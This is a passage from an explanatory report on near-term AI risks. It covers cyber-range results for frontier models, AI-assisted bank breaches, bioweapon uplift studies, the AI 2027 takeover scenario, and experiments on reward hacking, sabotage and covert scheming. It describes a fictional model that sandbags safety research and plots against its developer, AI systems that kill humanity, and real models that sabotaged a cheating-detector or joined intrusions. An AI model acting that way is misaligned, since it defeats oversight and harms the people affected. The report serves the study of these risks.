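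Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, told Axios that a state could also cause a blackout by accident if it lost control of an AI agent during an operation. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected the worst attack to hit one industry or a few chosen targets, because an attacker would not want to use up everything at once. Thousands of separate utilities run the American grid, so a successful attack would probably black out a region rather than the whole country.

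### What AI can already break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates their time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task they can complete with an 80 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The time horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

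Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure them, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

AISI also builds simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to solve, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Here are the main results of 2026:

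| Simulated target | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-defended company | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | None |
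| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 12 of 12 |

The most impressive result is on Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI spent five months building and experts from the NCSC reviewed for security. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in its earlier simulations, but not in this one, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models were given a goal and control of the research department's computers, and had to work out the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

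### What the simulations leave out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no human or AI security team to detect and remove intruders. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a real company's security team would have had that long to notice it. AISI has not shown whether the models could stay hidden for that long, and in The Last Ones they were not penalized for setting off alarms.

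Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it had to disable a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". Starting with this access is a serious limitation of the test, because breaking in from outside is often the hard part.

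But Zero Energy also lacked some weaknesses that real companies have, such as forgotten old machines and employees who click on bad links. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

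AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This fairly describes the models' skill, since they could do better with a bigger budget or a human partner. It is less convincing as a description of the danger, because a live security team could lower their success rate.

OpenAI reached a similar view of Astra in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was its first to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In tests by experts, Astra used previously unknown flaws to take over a computer through a well-protected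 web browser.

Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware, in which Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of these levels. But neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are probably only a rough guide to how difficult the challenges are for AI.

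Astra usually refuses when a member of the public asks it to attack a bank. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to talk it into forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts.

Open-weight models are the bigger problem because their users can remove the safeguards. Haigh estimates that they are four to six months behind the frontier in hacking and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Astra came out in September 2026, so the first of these could arrive between January and March 2027, just before the period in which Axios' insiders expect a disaster. AISI, which measured the gap before the sudden improvements of spring 2026, was more cautious and warned that its measurement could not predict whether open models would match those improvements.

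### The South Korean banks

From late September to early October 2026, someone used AI to break into a series of South Korean financial firms. Seven of them reported leaks that exposed the names, identity numbers, incomes, loan limits and other details of more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The victims included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, although the three had spent about $92 million on information security the year before.

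The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools and that its developer meant for security testing. CrowdStrike found that the attacker mostly ran it with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and also used two other models through Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The AI agents avoided the banks' core networks and tried systems for employees, contractors and loan brokers until they found weak ones.

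No bank had to close. KB Kookmin shut down the affected server, and the attackers reached no transaction data at KB Kookmin or Hana, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. The attacks are good evidence that AI can help criminals steal from badly protected systems, but they did not come close to cutting off a country's access to its money.

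CrowdStrike's evidence suggests that the attacker was a human who wanted money, because the attacker had asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Digital Trends, however, wrote that "rogue AI agents" had hit two of the banks. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* reported that the attacker had also asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in southern China. The CV may be fake, because the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

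The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which cited the Washington Post. In one attack, hackers broke into a company that stores backups for others, then used its connections to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 systems. ARTEX's developer had removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but criminals had it by then.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, detected an attack on 26 November and took several services offline as a precaution. It kept paying pensions and benefits as normal, according to *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (The Korea Times, 2026). The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government has not named any. In the South Korean case, by contrast, CrowdStrike's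 investigators could read the attacker's AI sessions.

### How much damage an attack could do

NotPetya, which involved no AI, is the best guide to what a very expensive cyberattack looks like. In June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence hid malicious code in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The code copied itself across company networks within hours and scrambled the files it found, with no working way to restore them. It spread far outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

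Amodei's figure would therefore require an attack tens of times worse than NotPetya. This is possible in principle. NotPetya had a fixed set of ways to spread and could not infect a computer on which all of them failed, whereas an AI agent could look for another way in. But NotPetya was a small program that could run on any machine it infected, while an agent needs a powerful computer to run its model, so defenders might be able to cut the agents off from their model.

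In 2023 Lloyd's of London estimated that a successful attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or less than 1 per cent of world output in that period. The estimate is 350 times the figure for NotPetya, but the two are not quite comparable, because Lloyd's counted economic output lost over several years. It is also based on a hypothetical scenario, and Lloyd's is a market that sells cyber insurance.

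Power cuts caused by hackers have so far been short. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for up to six hours. Staff drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand. A power cut would last much longer if the attack destroyed equipment, because utilities can wait a year or more for a large transformer. Mythos Preview's success against Cooling Tower is a reason to take this risk seriously, although Cooling Tower was a seven-step simulation with nobody defending it.

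An attack would probably end AI's deployment only if the public lost an essential service for weeks and investigators showed that the attack would not have succeeded without AI. The 2017 NotPetya attack spread through an update to accounting software, but companies did not give up accounting software or automatic updates afterward.

### A pathogen made with AI's help

An attack on health could be much deadlier. A chatbot might help someone without the right training make a dangerous virus. Most people who would want to do this lack the skill, so the risk depends on how much of that skill AI can supply.

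The best experiment on whether AI helps novices make a virus is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus but used no dangerous material. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the other group, so AI made no measurable difference to the main result.

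But so few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. If AI had doubled the success rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished, and the difference still would not have been statistically significant. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers combined these results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling.

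The trial also tested old models. It ran in the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. It is good evidence that chatbots did not give ordinary people a virologist's skills in 2025, but it cannot rule out that 2027 models will.

AISI's results are more worrying. Non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write workable plans for recreating a virus than those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so this conflicts less with Hong and colleagues' findings than it seems to. But AISI also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. If that holds up in a large trial, the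 need for practical skill, which stopped most of Hong's novices, will be a weaker protection.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first is whether a model could enable people with basic scientific training to make weapons that already exist. The company has kept special safeguards on its strongest models since May 2025 because it could not rule out that they had reached this level. The second threshold concerns new weapons that could be worse than any known one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are the company's own judgements about a product it wanted to sell, though its admission that the model could help a capable group is more believable because it reflects poorly on the product.

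A deadly outbreak would frighten people far more than a blackout, but it would be harder to blame on AI. Scientists still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and studying a virus would not reveal who advised its maker. Police might find the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, as CrowdStrike did in South Korea. Without them, a government would have little evidence of AI's role to show the public.

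A government that did have proof could also respond without shutting down ChatGPT. Very few customers need help with dangerous viruses, so developers could remove that knowledge from their models, and laboratories that sell genetic material could screen buyers more strictly. Open-weight models would again be the exception.

### Whether defenders could give up AI

Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary uses of AI, because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can also help the bank fix it. Security teams already use AI this way. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform.

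Joshua Saxe, who used to test the hacking abilities of Meta's models, argues in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. He points to the many bugs it has helped fix and its skill at watching networks for intruders. He also notes that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has never happened. Those failed predictions are a reason for caution about the insiders' dates, but they did not concern attackers who could buy a skilled hacker's work from AI for $168.

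Defenders are at a serious disadvantage because an attacker needs only one way in, while a hospital has to find and repair every weak point, often without interrupting care. *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk. Even if AI eventually favours defenders, those who have not yet used it could suffer badly in 2027.

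Early reactions to real attacks have favoured using more AI. After the bank breaches, South Korean regulators considered easing the rules that keep banks' internal systems apart from the internet, so that banks could use AI for defence. At an American panel on 2 December, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy called for a fund to help federal agencies fight attacks with AI, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Many security specialists think only AI can deal with attackers who use open-weight models.

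Some of the people making this argument sell AI or security products. The argument also protects only some deployments. It covers a bank's security team, which may need a frontier model, but not the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots for other things. A government could therefore let approved defenders keep using AI and cut off everyone else. Lutnick did this with Anthropic's two newest models for four days in June, and after a much worse attack the public might lose access for much longer.

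But such a ban would do little to stop the next attack if the attackers had used an open-weight model. A government that shut down ChatGPT after an attack like the one on the Korean banks would have left the attacker's main model untouched. Governments sometimes take useless measures in a panic, and this one might be popular at first. But the ban would hurt every business that relied on AI, and it would be hard to defend once a second attack succeeded.

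## The AI 2027 scenario and the argument for a takeover

Companies recovered from NotPetya, and people could probably recover from a much worse attack, but nobody could recover from a takeover by AI systems. The best-known account of how a takeover might happen soon is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025.

Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. His 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI proved remarkably accurate, though *Introducing AI 2027*, on his co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists a few misses, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came. AI 2027 drew more varied reactions. US Vice-President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview, while cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible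 destruction of humanity*.

Marcus's description is literally true, and Eli Lifland and his co-authors would not object to it much. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the events they describe, but their median dates were later. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A story with hundreds of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so the useful question is which steps its ending depends on.

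### AI that speeds up AI research

In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds models that are especially good at AI research, and each model helps build the next. AI 2027 expresses this help as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
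|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Write code under careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Run experiments almost as well as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Write code better than any human, and faster | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in large teams | Do most of the company's research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Do AI research better than any human | 50 |

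By December 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, which AI 2027 defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Researchers call such a rapid increase in AI capability an intelligence explosion.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than the multipliers suggest, because they apply only to algorithms, which AI 2027 credits with about half of that progress. The rest comes from additional computing power, which grows at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress a little over five times faster. Bottlenecks also limit the multipliers themselves. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This workforce only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, partly because experiments still need time on scarce chips.

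China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and by the autumn China's leading developer is about two months behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain's leaders use this narrow lead as their main argument against slowing down.

Agent-3 also reasons in a way that people cannot read. Current models work through hard problems by writing text, in which each word or part of a word carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead feeds long lists of numbers back into itself, each of which could carry more than 1,000 times as much. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". In April 2025, its authors believed that no leading company had used it in a frontier model, and they guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027.

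### How Agent-4 turns against its developer

OpenBrain's written rules for its models include a requirement to be honest. But it trains them mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and it can check their honesty only on questions with clear answers. On other questions, an answer that only looks honest earns the same reward as an honest one. Agent-3 therefore flatters its users and sometimes conceals its failures, although it does not plot against the company.

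Agent-4 receives much more of this training and comes to pursue research progress and influence for their own sake. It secretly does poor work on research that might expose it, and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. It does not try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain already relies on it for cybersecurity and much of its daily work, and an escape would jeopardise its improving position.

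OpenBrain discovers the problem when it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. The noise should make their work worse, but it makes them better at some safety research, which suggests that they had been holding back on purpose. Tools that look for patterns in the model's internal activity also raise alarms, though they are known to give false ones. The evidence is only circumstantial, and *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that a real company would have caught nothing.

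In October 2027 someone leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The public is furious, and foreign governments demand a pause. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which soon becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. AI 2027 suggests that December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could still regain control. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and the economy booms. The American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to build robot factories and weapons, then negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves the AI systems on both sides. In mid-2030, the treaty's joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because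 people are in the way of its expansion.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside experts and questions isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company goes back to older models, then builds new ones that reason in readable English. The first of these speeds up algorithmic research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. OpenBrain loses its lead, and the government saves the project by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' chips. Superintelligence arrives safely in April 2028, under the control of a small committee.

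In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, Max Harms called the race ending "the only realistic path presented". He thought the slowdown ending depended on "wildly optimistic miracles". He has a point about the timing, because OpenBrain goes from a model that deceives it to one with the intended aims in about three months, during a race with China.

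AI use increases in both endings of AI 2027. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 is withdrawn, but a much more capable model is on sale within eight months. In the race ending, AI runs the factories and advises the government, and it keeps running after nearly all the people are dead. A takeover would end human control over deployment without stopping the systems. After 2030, there would be no customers for AI or any other product. So a takeover is a terrible outcome of deploying AI, but it would not end deployment by making people give AI up.

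### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

*AI 2027* is a story, and readers can reject it by doubting one of its dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, tried to avoid this weakness in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They give no date. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI systems without understanding how they work inside, so they cannot directly set a system's aims.
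2. Training a system to behave well gives it aims that produce good behaviour in training. In new situations, those aims will lead to results that nobody intended.
3. A superintelligence with almost any such aims would do better with more resources and without people who could switch it off, and few such aims would require keeping humans alive.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
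5. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to win, and a failure on the first system that is strong enough would be permanent.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

Most AI researchers would accept the first premise. The second has the most direct evidence and the most contested analogy, which compares AI training to evolution. Evolution "trained" humans to eat food that helped them survive and reproduce by giving them a taste for sweetness. Humans then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system's aims to diverge from its training in the same way, and they think no one can predict what it will pursue instead. But developers can, imperfectly, read an AI system's thoughts, test it in invented situations and correct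 bad habits during training, and evolution had no equivalent for humans. The analogy therefore shows that aims can drift far from what training rewarded, but it doesn't show that they must.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a system with slightly wrong aims could still have enough concern for people, or enough respect for instructions, to leave people alive. Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, for example, has the wrong aims but mostly does what it is told. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a much more capable system will find more extreme ways to satisfy its aims, so a small error in those aims will have large effects.

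The fifth premise is the hardest to answer. Once a system had taken power, nobody could fix it the way a developer can fix a chatbot that misbehaves. The usual reply is that capabilities will grow in small steps, and developers can use each trusted model to check the next. The slowdown ending relies on this plan, which works only if the steps are small and the first model is trustworthy. An intelligence explosion would make both less likely.

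The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it may be false even if each one is probably true, and the book's title expresses far more certainty than the evidence for any of them supports. The argument also gives no reason to expect a takeover by the end of 2028, because it covers only what happens after somebody builds a superintelligence. The case for a takeover that soon depends on forecasts like those behind *AI 2027*.

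### How the scenario's predictions have done

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published early in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. It later revised the figure to "more like 75%".

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The authors had expected the best model to score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 per cent. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Counting each prediction equally instead gives an average of 75 per cent.

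At 65 per cent of the original pace, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors think growth in computing power and staff will slow, so they move the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At 75 per cent, without that adjustment, it would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. A difference of ten percentage points therefore determines whether superintelligence arrives before or after the end of 2028.

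Even if all of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were correct, they would be little evidence that its ending is right. AI 2027 bases its forecasts through 2026 on existing trends and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after that. The 2025 predictions also don't test whether a model would plot against its developer in 2027.

Their forecasts have moved in both directions. They track a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the next update moved the forecasters' dates slightly earlier again. Others were more doubtful about 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of the "powerful AI"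 that Anthropic had predicted for early 2027 at about 6 per cent.

### The dispute over the timeline model

*AI 2027* supports its dates with a computer model of how fast AI's time horizon would grow. The most thorough published criticism of the model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who goes by titotal (2025).

The dispute is mainly about a curve called superexponential. On an ordinary exponential curve, the time horizon doubles at regular intervals. On the model's superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Adding up the whole infinite series gives

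4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it begins at one minute or one week. If a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the curve reaches that level in about 27 months starting from one hour and about 33 months starting from one minute. A starting time horizon 60 times shorter delays the result by only six months, whereas on an ordinary exponential curve with four-month doublings it would delay it by nearly two years. The forecast depends much more on the assumption that progress will accelerate than on what AI can do today.

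titotal objected that the authors had not justified this curve well, either in theory or by showing that it fitted the historical data. The author of *The practical value of flawed models* had independently distrusted the curve and set its probability to about zero when running the code. The authors also admitted that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not show a curve that their model had produced. They replaced it in December 2025.

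Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it had let people like titotal find its faults. He had released a revised version in June 2025, just before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it. In July the authors made further changes that moved the median date back by a year and a half. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

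That complaint is fair because a trend can speed up for good reasons, such as AI helping with AI research, before this is clear in the data. But "least bad" is a low standard for a model that produces dates, and a year and a half is a large correction to a forecast of events about two years away.

### From two working days to a working month

A simpler calculation avoids the disputed curve. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also measures time horizons on software tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate. In March 2026 it measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings needed to get from one to the other is

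log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4.

METR's data suggest several possible speeds. The time horizon doubled about every seven months over the longer period since 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, every 89 days by one estimate and every four months by others. Here is when a model would reach a working month and a working year at each speed:

| Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027, after about 10 months | November 2027 |
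| 4 months | May 2027, after about 14 months | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028, after about 24 months | April 2030 |

These dates are fairly early even at the slowest speed, but they are for a 50 per cent success rate, and no company would replace its programmers with a system that failed at half of its month-long projects. In METR's earlier measurements, the time horizon at 80 per cent success was about a fifth as long as at 50 per cent. Starting from a fifth of 16 hours adds 2.3 doublings, or about nine months at the middle speed.

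The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. If the real figure in March was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a computer can usually score, while programmers spend much of their month working out what the goal should be.

In *AI 2027*, models reach 80 per cent reliability by March 2027 on tasks that take a skilled person years. None of the speeds in the table would bring models close to that by then. For the scenario to stay on schedule, progress would need to have sped up a great deal by now.

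### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Suppose an improvement makes AI researchers twice as productive. If the next equally large improvement takes less than twice as much work, it will arrive sooner than the last one, and progress will accelerate. If it takes more, it will arrive later, and the acceleration will fade. Cunningham and colleagues studied feedback loops of this kind in a September 2026 paper. Progress is less likely to keep accelerating if each improvement also requires more chips, because AI cannot produce chips as quickly as code.

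Direct evidence of acceleration is mixed. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median respondent reported that their coding productivity had doubled. The *AI 2027* team thinks this implies much less than a doubling in the overall pace of AI research, because experiments still take time to run.

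In the AI 2027 scenario, AI nearly doubles the pace of software research by the end of 2026, with a multiplier of 1.9. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. A company could miss a multiplier of 1.5 in its own data, because it cannot rerun the same year without AI. But it would probably notice a multiplier of 10, which the scenario reaches in June 2027.

In a 2026 paper, 22 researchers took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is slightly later than in *AI 2027*, and automating such projects would still fall short of making the whole field move 50 times faster. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as other technologies have, doubt even the later dates.

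### Experiments on misaligned behaviour

The scenario also requires that training for results can produce a model that sabotages safety research. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

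This resembles Agent-4's behaviour, but the researchers had made it likely by teaching the model how to cheat and choosing tasks that rewarded cheating. They also found a simple remedy. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated but mostly did not develop the other bad behaviour.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train such behaviour away. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Across more than 180 test situations where the models could break a rule or hide information, the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

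That is a thirtyfold improvement, but the trained models also wrote more often that they might be taking a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced misbehaviour, so some of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers face the same problem with Agent-3. Its rate of dishonesty falls during training, and they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

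These studies support the claim that training can produce misaligned behaviour and make it hard to measure. They are much weaker evidence that a model could keep the same secret plan for months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no such plan, and they left messages where investigators could find them. In the scenario, Agent-4 stays in its data centre and does most of its work well.

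### Whether people would stop in time

The investigators of the July attack could study the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning in English. In *AI 2027*, this advantage disappears in March 2027, when neuralese replaces written reasoning. *AI 2027* concedes that if models that automate AI research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenAI's monitors were still reading its models' written reasoning in late 2026. If the leading developers decided to give up readable reasoning, that would be one of the clearest signs that the scenario was becoming more likely.

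OpenAI has also been more willing to stop than the fictional company was. It paused in September over a fairly minor incident, whereas OpenBrain's committee split 6–4 in October 2027 despite far more worrying evidence. But OpenAI's pause lasted only 11 days, and a real company in OpenBrain's position would lose most of its research workforce by pausing, with no obvious date for getting it back.

Competition could make that choice harder than it is in the scenario. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but in early 2026 the team behind it judged the gap between the leading American companies to be two months at most. A company with a nine-month lead can spend three months on safety and still be ahead, but one with a lead of a few weeks can't unless its rivals stop too.

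Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to ban the development of superintelligence worldwide, which would halt frontier training across the industry before any disaster. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the *AI 2027* team instead called for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, so that the last stretch to superintelligence would take perhaps a decade rather than a year. Under this plan, companies would continue to develop more capable models and would have no reason to stop selling their existing ones.

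## Model collapse: whether AI could ruin its own training data

Model collapse is the prediction that each AI model will make the next one worse, whereas *AI 2027* predicts that each will help build a better one. Chatbots fill the web with text, developers train new models on that text, and these models copy the old ones' mistakes and add their own. In the worst case, new models would eventually be useless.

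### A model that learned from itself

The claim is well known mostly because of a paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to produce another dataset, and so on.

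The published samples go up to the ninth generation. When the prompt was a passage about medieval church towers, the original model wrote about church architecture, though it dated one church to both the 18th and the 19th century. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Unusual text disappeared first. Over the generations, the output became concentrated on sentences the first model would have been likely to produce. Later models also produced a few sentences the first never would have, because errors had accumulated.

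The measured damage was milder than the jackrabbit example suggests. In *Position*, a critical review of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that in a 2023 version of the experiment, the models' perplexity rose, fell slightly and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. The team also generated text with beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation and so removes unusual wording. Chatbots usually choose their words more randomly.

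### Why rare cases vanish first

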